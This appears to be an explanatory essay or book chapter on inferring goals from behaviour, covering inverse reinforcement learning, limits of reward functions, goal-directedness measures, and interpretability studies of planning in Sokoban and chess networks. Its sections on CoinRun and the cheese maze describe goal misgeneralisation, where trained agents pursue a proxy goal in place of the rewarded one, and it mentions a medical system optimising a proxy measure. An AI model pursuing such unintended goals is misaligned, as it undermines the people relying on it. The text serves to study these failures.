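Researchers have found overimitation in many societies, to varying degrees. Berl and Hewlett (2015) tested the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, and found that Aka children copied fewer useless steps than Aka adults. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) found that boys copied such steps more than girls across the cultures it compared. These differences suggest that children partly learn when faithful copying is worthwhile, and that overimitation is unlikely to be a fixed human reflex.

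### A robot that copies and a robot that infers

Engineers who want a machine to learn from demonstrations also have to choose whether it should copy the result or the movements. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely suggested that research on infants could guide them, since one-year-olds can use what they infer about goals both when they imitate and when they emulate.

A machine that copies actions can use *behavioural cloning*. It records which action a the demonstrator took in each situation s, then adjusts its policy π to make those actions as probable as possible:

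maximise Σ log π(a | s)

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine instead looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated actions a sensible plan, as in inverse planning. It then makes its own plan to obtain that reward.

Imagine a corridor of seven squares, numbered from west to east. A person repeatedly starts in square 4 and walks east to square 7 to pick up a cup, which stands on a red mat. A copying robot that records only its position learns to go east from squares 4, 5 and 6. A robot that infers a reward might conclude that the person wanted to reach the cup, or that the person wanted to reach the mat. All three robots then start from square 4:

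| Layout | Copies the actions | Infers "reach the cup" | Infers "reach the mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and mat in square 7 | Finds the cup | Finds the cup | Finds the cup |
| Cup and mat in square 1 | Goes to 7, finds nothing | Finds the cup | Finds the cup |
| Cup in square 1, mat in square 7 | Goes to 7, finds the mat | Finds the cup | Goes to 7, finds the mat |

The copying robot fails as soon as the cup moves. It would also have nothing to copy if it started in square 2, where the person never stood. The robot that inferred the wrong goal copes with the first change and fails at the second. (A network trained by reward can go wrong in a similar way, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.)

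Repeating the original demonstration a thousand times would not help a robot work out whether the person wants the cup or the mat, because both goals predict the same three steps. A single demonstration with the cup in square 1 and the mat in square 7 would help. With β set to 1, each step west has a probability of 0.88 if the person wants the cup and 0.12 if the person wants the mat. If each goal starts with a probability of 0.5, the first step west raises the cup's probability to 0.88, and the third raises it to 0.998.

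Varied demonstrations help the copying robot too. If it also records where the cup is and sees people fetch cups from many squares, it can learn to go east when the cup is to the east and west when the cup is to the west. Its behaviour in the corridor would then match that of a robot that had inferred the right goal.

Suppose the person always rings a bell in square 5. A robot that has inferred the goal "reach the cup" skips the bell, as the chimpanzees skipped the top hole. This saves time if the bell does nothing. But if the bell warns people about to come round a corner, the robot has left out something the person cared about. The robot that copies every action still rings it.

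## What behaviour alone can show about a goal

A robot that has copied people fetching cups from many squares may behave exactly like one that has inferred that they want the cup. An observer who sees only the robots' movements then cannot tell them apart. Computer scientists have worked out how far this problem extends and which assumptions or experiments reduce it, but they first needed precise ways to write down a goal.

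### Ways to write down a goal

The simplest way to specify a goal is as a condition on the state of the world, such as "the cup is in the robot's hand". Classical planning programs use goals of this kind. A reward function carries more detail because it assigns a number to each state or action. For example, it can add 10 points for getting the cup and subtract 1 for every step. A third option is a short scoring program that can count events and track their order. Such a program might award a point for each ball that bounces off a wall before landing in a box.

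*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes a goal's form from its meaning. The form is the expression itself, such as a table of rewards, and the meaning is how the goal ranks possible ways of behaving. Two forms can have nearly the same meaning but differ in usefulness. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" recommend much the same behaviour, but the first is easier to plan from because a person can start with one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

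A small change in how a goal is expressed can also change its meaning by accident. Suppose a runner training for a marathon adds a reward for each day they beat the previous day's time. Unless slower days carry a matching penalty, the runner can get the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again.

Goals also combine differently from behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned two routes to a big piece of cheese. One bends to one side to collect a small blue piece, and the other bends to the opposite side to collect a small pink piece. If the rat now wants all three pieces, averaging the two routes could send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. Giving an agent two familiar goals at once is therefore a good test of whether it can do more than blend stored behaviours.

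### A rule that no reward can express

Many researchers assume that a reward function can express any goal, an idea known as the *reward hypothesis*. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a walker passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each. The rule to turn the same way at both, wherever that leads, is about the process. A reward function that expresses this rule must reward both left-left and right-right more than left-right and right-left.

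Write r₁(L) for the reward for turning left at the first junction, r₂(R) for turning right at the second, and so on. If the walker passes each junction once, the totals for the two acceptable policies add up to

[r₁(L) + r₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(R)]

and the totals for the two forbidden ones add up to

[r₁(L) + r₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(L)]

Both lines contain the same four numbers, so their sums are equal and the acceptable policies can't both beat the forbidden ones. Discounting the rewards at the second junction doesn't change this.

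The result also holds if the walker's turns affect which junction comes next, or if the walker keeps returning to the same two junctions. In these cases the proof uses the *policy-improvement theorem*. If an agent switches to a different action in one state, and that action is worth at least as much there as the old one, then the new policy is at least as good as the old policy from every state.

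Suppose left-left beats both mixed policies, measured from the start. Each mixed policy differs from left-left at only one junction, so for a walker who otherwise always turns left, turning right at either junction must be worth strictly less than turning left. Left-left is then the only optimal policy, because it takes the strictly best action in every state. If right-right also beat both mixed policies, the same argument would make it the only optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

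Abel and colleagues used the opposite rule, choosing a different action in each state, which is the same problem with the labels swapped in one state. They also mention the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Such rules cause difficulty because the correct choice in one place depends on the choice made in another. "Always turn right" does not, because it needs only a reward for each right turn. The team also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions tested, reward functions could not express some of these sets, so the two-state example is not unusual.

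Adding the previous turn to the state removes the obstacle. The second junction then counts as two states, "arrived after turning left" and "arrived after turning right". A reward of 1 for turning left after a left turn, or right after a right turn, gives both acceptable policies a total of 1 and both forbidden ones 0.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples but no general conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out such conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. These conditions include the standard axioms of rational choice and, in effect, a requirement that adding the same experience before two possible futures never reverses which one is better. The walker's rule breaks this requirement because turning left next is better after a left turn and worse after a right turn.

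Pursuing a goal about outcomes can also require remembering what happened before. Suppose someone receives either no coin or one coin by chance, may then take one more, and cares above all about a predictable total. They should take the coin only if they received none, so that the total is always one. To do this, they need to remember whether they received a coin.

An observer who assumes that rewards depend only on places and turns might therefore wrongly conclude that the walker has no goal. The observer's choice of states also affects what counts as an outcome. If the state includes the walker's history, "having turned the same way twice" is an outcome. Amir and colleagues avoid the restriction to places and turns by defining a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over whole sequences of actions and observations, so a goal can cover how something happens as well as what results.

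### Same behaviour, opposite goals

Suppose an observer has a suitable way to write goals and knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this is still not enough to identify the person's goal. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

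p(R) = π

The observer sees only π, and very different pairs of planner and reward can produce it. Three of them fit a person who always walks towards a cup:

| Planner | Reward for a step towards the cup | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 | Walks to the cup |
| Takes the worst action | −1 | Walks to the cup |
| Gives a fixed response to each situation and ignores rewards | 0 | Walks to the cup |

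Moving the cup doesn't separate the first two, because a planner that reverses every preference always cancels out a reward function with its signs reversed. Outcome devaluation doesn't separate them either, since making the cup irrelevant would set both rewards to 0. Devaluation would identify a person with fixed responses only if those responses didn't depend on whether the cup was still worth having.

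Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not identify the right planner and reward here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs. The fixed-response pair is also close to the shortest possible, because every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and this one adds only an instruction to ignore rewards.

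A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. The account would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. All such comparisons of length assume a reasonable programming language.

The result about fixed responses is less damaging than it looks, because the shortest program for producing a huge list of sensible responses may be one that computes how to reach the cup. That program still does planning, even if we call its output "fixed responses".

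The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. It combines the opposite reward with an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants. Accepting it by mistake would matter in practice, because a machine that served the reversed reward would work against the person. Dennett's intentional stance rules out such an agent only because the observer assumes from the start that agents are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want.

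Inverse planning assumes that mistakes are random, so it works badly when they are systematic. Someone who resolves every morning to stop smoking and gives in every evening will look like someone who simply wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

### Changing the environment

If the observer assumes that the agent is rational, experiments can resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of this uncertainty. The first is harmless, because some reward functions express the same preferences in different ways. In their setting, doubling every reward or adding 5 to the reward in every state does not change what the agent does. The second arises when different preferences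 produce the same behaviour in one environment, as with the cup and the mat.

In one maze, an agent takes the shortest route to a square x from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. An observer can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, y must be worth something to it, and the distances indicate how much.

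An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can measure every reward in two stages. In the first, the agent chooses between pairs of states in a knockout tournament that finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In the second, the agent chooses between staying in a given state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of leading to the best state, the given state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). Each choice in this stage halves the range of possible values.

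The number of experiments grows only logarithmically because each one can test many states at once. For 100 states, it takes seven experiments to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven to place all the others to within 0.01, for a total of 21.

Real experimenters rarely have so much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. The largest reward was 10, and with a single maze, even their best estimate of the rewards was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

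These experiments do not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. An agent that always chose what it valued most would make the same choices in every maze and gamble as an agent that had the opposite values and always chose what it valued least. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the method requires an agent that sees its whole environment, chooses optimally and adapts perfectly to new environments. They think agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

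### Predicting an agent somewhere new

An agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs, so knowing its goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can predict under the generous assumptions that the agent maximises a known measure of success and has correct beliefs about what each of its decisions leads to in the environment where it was observed.

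Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It wants as many good outcomes as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients in the original environment have healthy blood pressure. The system then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Two causal models fit everything that happened in the original environment but disagree about the new one:

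| Treatment | Good outcomes in the original environment | In the new clinic, first model | In the new clinic, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system's earlier behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, but in the new clinic it will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second.

The observer can still work out limits on what the system believes. Of every 100 patients, 40 already have healthy blood pressure, and among these B works for all 40 and A for 20. The observer has no data on how the other 60 would respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. A could help all of them and B none, or the other way round. The system may therefore believe anything from "B helps 40 fewer patients than A" to "B helps 80 more".

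More relevant experience narrows this range. If 90 of the 100 patients began with healthy blood pressure, and the treatments worked equally well for them, B would help between 35 and 55 more patients. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose B. Observing the agent in several environments also helps, as in Amin and Singh's experiments.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the range again. A system may have learned to pursue its own measure of health, a *proxy* that usually agrees with the official one. If the outcome is good by the proxy in at least 90% of the cases in which it is good by the official measure, the limits in the original example become 64 fewer patients and 82 more. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the official measure, past behaviour sets no limits. It also sets none if the system learns that its environment has changed and the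 observer doesn't know what the system believes about the change.

These are limits on what an observer can prove without knowing how the agent's model works, and a guess may often be right. In the walker's courtyard, an observer could reasonably expect someone heading for the kiosk to go round a new wall, but this assumes the walker has ordinary beliefs about walls, which the observer has not inferred from behaviour alone.

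### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses how strongly behaviour supports the idea that an agent is pursuing a particular goal. Building on Dennett's intentional stance, it counts an agent as goal-directed to the extent that assuming the agent has the goal helps to predict what it does.

To turn a goal into predictions, they use the policy that achieves a given level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness of this kind is called *entropy*, which gives the measure its name, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. In standard reinforcement learning problems, such a policy π_β chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the action's value, allowing for equally random choices later, and β plays the same role as in inverse planning. If there are n actions to choose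 from,

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))]

The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the agent does when it follows its policy π. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each action, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it. The measure uses the value of β that gives the best predictions, so an agent can get a high score without acting perfectly.

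Suppose an agent has four actions at each step, one worth 1 and the others worth 0, and its choice doesn't affect later steps. If it takes the best action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 97, or about 4.57. The score per step is

0.97 × ln 0.97 + 0.03 × ln 0.01 − ln 0.25 ≈ 1.22

in *nats*, the units that come from using natural logarithms.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Best-fitting β | MEG per step |
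|---|---|---|
| 25% (random choice) | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.95 | 0.45 nats |
| 97% | 4.57 | 1.22 nats |
| 100% | Infinite | 1.39 nats |

A score of 1.22 means that a typical step multiplies by about 3.4 the odds that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. The evidence adds up over a long task, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

The measure gives the same score, 0.19, to a mouse that runs towards cheese 80% of the time and a mouse that runs away from it 80% of the time, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random behaviour a negative score would separate the two mice. That adjustment assumes that agents pursue what they value, and Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that an assumption of this kind is necessary.

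When many policies would reach a goal, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the team enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the goal-directedness score of an agent with the best possible policy fell. The score stayed high when the team instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

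The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If an agent's own actions count as the outcome, any agent that never varies its response to a situation gets the maximum score. A rat that always turns right would count as perfectly goal-directed towards turning right. And if an agent's choices can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the final one. Suppose Anscombe's man at the pump can affect the people who drink from the tank only by filling it. He would then score at least as high for filling the tank as for poisoning them, so the score can't show which outcome he ultimately cares about.

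### A planner and a lookup table

MEG depends only on an agent's policy and its environment, so it can't show how the agent chooses its actions. For example, one program might plan the shortest route to a cup in a five-by-five maze. Someone could record its move for every combination of its 25 possible positions and the cup's 25 in a table of 625 entries. A second program could then look up each move in the table instead of planning. Both programs have the same policy, so they have the same MEG score.

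Changing the maze can show which program relies on a table. If someone builds a wall across the usual route, the planner goes round it, while the program with the table keeps walking into it. But a program with a larger table that included entries for that wall would also go round it, and with entries for a worthless cup it would pass a devaluation test too.

But tables soon become very large. The maze has 40 places where a wall could separate neighbouring squares, so it has 2⁴⁰ possible layouts, more than a trillion. An agent with a modest memory that finds good routes in layouts chosen at random can't be looking up a separate answer for each one.

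Varied tests can therefore rule out simple memorisation, but several other computations could still explain the behaviour. The agent might search through possible routes, or it might have learned a compact rule that produces a good move without comparing routes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that working out a network's algorithm could reveal which outcomes it pursues, and that such conclusions might hold up better when the environment changes.

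## Plans and goals inside game-playing networks

Reading a conventional program's code would show whether it plans its route or looks up its moves in a table. Neural networks have no readable code, so researchers rely on probes and interventions to find out whether a network plans. Simple games suit this work because researchers know in advance what a goal or plan would have to contain.

### The coin at the end of the level

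In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

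This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correctly specified, but in the training levels "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The test resembles the cross maze, except that Langosco's team moved the reward instead of the starting point. Their result shows that the agent was not heading for the coin, but several explanations remain. It might have been heading for the far end, following a direction as the rats did in the shifted pool, or using a rule to press the right-hand button unless something was in the way.

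To narrow this down, the team made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran through it in all 114 cases. The network's *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides training but does not choose the actions, had learned something different. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. There may therefore be no single answer to what this network's goal was.

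An agent can also learn to pursue a middle step in Anscombe's chain as if it were the final goal. In another of the team's games, keys open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. When the team tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

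Success rates can make such failures look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and often just ran into it on the way.

More varied training helps, just as separating the cup from the mat helps a robot. Langosco's team greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. But an agent's success with moved coins does not show how it represents them.

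### A network that tracks the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five group of squares in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

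In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini's team could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that compared route lengths would not be influenced by straight-line distance, so this one seems to have responded partly to how close the cheese looked.

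The network processes its view of the maze in a series of layers. Each layer contains many *channels*, which are grids of numbers laid out like the maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels had high values where the cheese was. The team replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

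The researchers then raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. These channels therefore carry information about the cheese's location that the network uses.

However, the edits worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner, so the training location still influenced the agent. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network tracks the cheese in other ways too. When the team subtracted the pattern of activity that the cheese produces, the agent became less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the pattern again had no effect.

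These channels, which Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal, are more safely described as representing the location of something the network tends to approach. Editing them changes where the cheese seems to be, but not how the network responds to cheese. The edits also provide no evidence of a plan, because the network could be choosing one step at a time towards that location.

### Sokoban

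Better evidence of plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which may make the puzzle unsolvable. The value of a push can therefore depend on pushes made much later.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such games, the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC. The version that later researchers examined has three layers, each of which stores an activity pattern for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It has no built-in planner or model of the game and is trained without a model, but it plays about as well as programs that plan with an explicit one.

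In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network plans internally. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For any square, one predicts whether the agent will later step onto it and from which direction, and the other predicts whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the network's activity. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows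 usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar representations in a DRC they had trained themselves. Their agent probe predicted the direction the agent would leave a square, rather than the direction it would arrive from. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

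### Plans that improve with time

Bush's team followed the arrows from tick to tick. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels, a short path appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. The researchers take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, although this part of their evidence is a set of selected examples.

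The agent also had to stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' readings matched the agent's later actions increasingly well over those ticks. An agent that looked up one fixed move for each board would gain nothing from waiting.

In the study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. The extra time mainly prevented hasty moves. Without the extra time, in levels where the first box could block the rest, the agent tended to push that box onto a target about four steps too early.

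The agent sometimes gained time on its own by walking in circles before it made an irreversible push. The plan decoded with the probes changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which supports the idea that circling gives the network time to compute and is not simply a waste of moves.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush's team built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for one of the boxes. The agent normally took the short route. They added activity patterns from the probes to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to mark the first step of the long route with its direction. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of about the same size.

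| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns, range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

In the examples the team shows, the arrows on other squares also changed to fit the new route, so the edits seem to have changed a plan and not just the next move. But the levels were specially designed, and the researchers had to repeat the "never" edit at every step.

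Taufeeque's team found that, on ordinary hard levels, a single edit to a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases. Many failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. Once the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

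Edits to the agent's own planned movements worked in only 7.1% of cases in these levels. Later work suggested that this is because planned movements affect the agent's next action only when it is not pushing a box. The agent's route to a box therefore seems to depend on its plan for the box.

### How the network builds a path

Probes and edits show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "box goes right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Other channels mark features such as the targets, or collect the next move.

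The network's view of the board first raises the values next to boxes, targets and the agent. *Kernels*, small tables of weights, then calculate each square's new value from the values around it. Some kernels extend a path forwards from a box or the agent, and others extend a path backwards from a target. The kernels that extend a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.

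Targets and obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing. If a path runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over. If two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This explains why the network tends to choose short routes even though the path values don't record length. If a path grows by one square per tick at each end, a route of six pushes is complete after three ticks, while a route of ten takes five. By then the short route may already have suppressed the long one. The real kernels can extend a path by more than one square per tick, but shorter routes still finish sooner. The researchers used this principle to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

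Several experiments support this account. Deleting what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Deleting the contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. In one level, the network normally erased a path that ran into a wall. When the team forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network tried to continue the path through the wall.

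The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This would be hard to explain if the kernels did not build paths.

The kernels also encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the world. "Model-free" describes how the network learned, but its internal computation can still include some defining features of model-based control.

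In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) provide a partial check on the earlier study by Bush's team. They gave a group of AI agents the trained network and the research question, but no web access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. They did better on findings from probes than on findings from interventions, and they missed that paths grow from both ends. The check is not fully independent, because Chung worked on both studies and the original paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents.

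Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. They argue that the path values act as the network's estimate of how good each push would be. This is reasonable if erasing dead ends and keeping the stronger path count as weighing options. But the estimates leave out the 0.1 penalty for each step in training. In their 2024 study, they also looked for a value attached to each whole plan and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not produce several plans and then pick the best. The mechanism they found later is consistent with this, because paths compete square by square and not as complete plans.

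### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban networks have a memory and several ticks in which to build a plan, but the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The program normally combines this network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without that search to find out whether it looks ahead by itself.

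They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player's rook then gives checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner's team made a small change to the board that affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. Then, as the network processed the original board, they replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the changed board. When they did this for the square where the third move would end, the effect was equivalent, on average, to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move would end, the most influential other square in each puzzle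 had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

The team also found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a network with random weights.

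The puzzles were chosen because they seem to require looking ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The evidence for the seventh was weak, and the results differed greatly between types of position. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles for signs that the network considers alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. This is closer to a comparison of plans than anything Jenner's team had tested.

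### When look-ahead loses

Overtrained rats and mice can still know an action's outcome when that knowledge no longer controls what they do. Something similar happens in the chess network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move would rank first at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

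Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with its square affected the probability of the correct first move. But the last layers shifted towards safe play, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. In 97% of the puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the result of the game rated the position after the correct move higher. So, as in CoinRun, the part that selected the action and the part that estimated its value gave conflicting results.

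The team then edited the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This suggests that a learned preference for safety had overridden the look-ahead. However, in a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had previously solved. The edit may have helped partly by making the network favor riskier moves, which is useful in puzzles because their solutions often involve sacrifices.

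### Separating rules, plans and goals

Every planning program consists of simple rules if one looks closely enough, so the network may have a plan even though the Sokoban kernels are simple rules. A better test is what the rules produce. A network with a plan represents later moves, and these representations control what it later does, whereas a network that has learned only rules for playing turns the current board into a next move without representing later ones. If the network has made the plan for a goal, it also represents an outcome and changes the plan when that outcome changes.

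Two edits, made before the agent starts to move, would help to separate these possibilities:

| What the researcher edits | Rules for the next move only | A plan without a goal | A plan made for a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later step of the route | There is no such step to edit | The agent takes the edited step when it gets there | The agent takes the edited step and adjusts the rest of the route to reach the target |
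| The internal location of the target | The next move may change | The agent keeps to its old route | The whole route changes so that it ends in the new place |

The Sokoban experiments have largely carried out the first edit, and the results rule out an agent that has rules only for its next move. The second edit is the natural next step. If Taufeeque's account of the mechanism is right, the network should start building a new path backwards from the edited target. Researchers would have to repeat the edit at every tick, because the network keeps receiving the real board. Mini's team made a similar edit to the location of the cheese, and the agent changed course, but they did not look for representations of its later steps.

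The chess network is an intermediate case. Later moves influence its present choice, so it does more than apply rules to the current position. But the version that Jenner's team studied receives only the current board and stores nothing between moves, so it has to work out the next part of any plan again on each turn.

Dickinson's definition also requires a representation of the outcome's current value, which even a network that passed both tests might not have. The usual devaluation test is impossible here because the trained network no longer learns and receives no reward signal while it plays, so there is no way to signal to it that filling a target has become worthless. Subtracting the cheese pattern mostly had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it is not a clear substitute for devaluation.

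Researchers could use a modified version of Sokoban to test whether the current value of an outcome controls a network's plan. They would train the network on levels with red and blue targets and a light that shows which colour currently earns a reward. The light would never change during a training level. In the test, they would wait until the network had formed paths to the red targets and then edit only the activity that represents the light. If those paths faded and new ones grew towards the blue targets, the current value of the outcome would be controlling the plan.

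## Goals in language-model agents

Unlike a Sokoban network, which learns its goal from rewards in training, a language-model agent usually gets its goal from a written instruction. A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes, such as "buy 100 shares", and adds the results to the model's input. An agent told to minimise a fund's carbon emissions may do so without any training on that goal.

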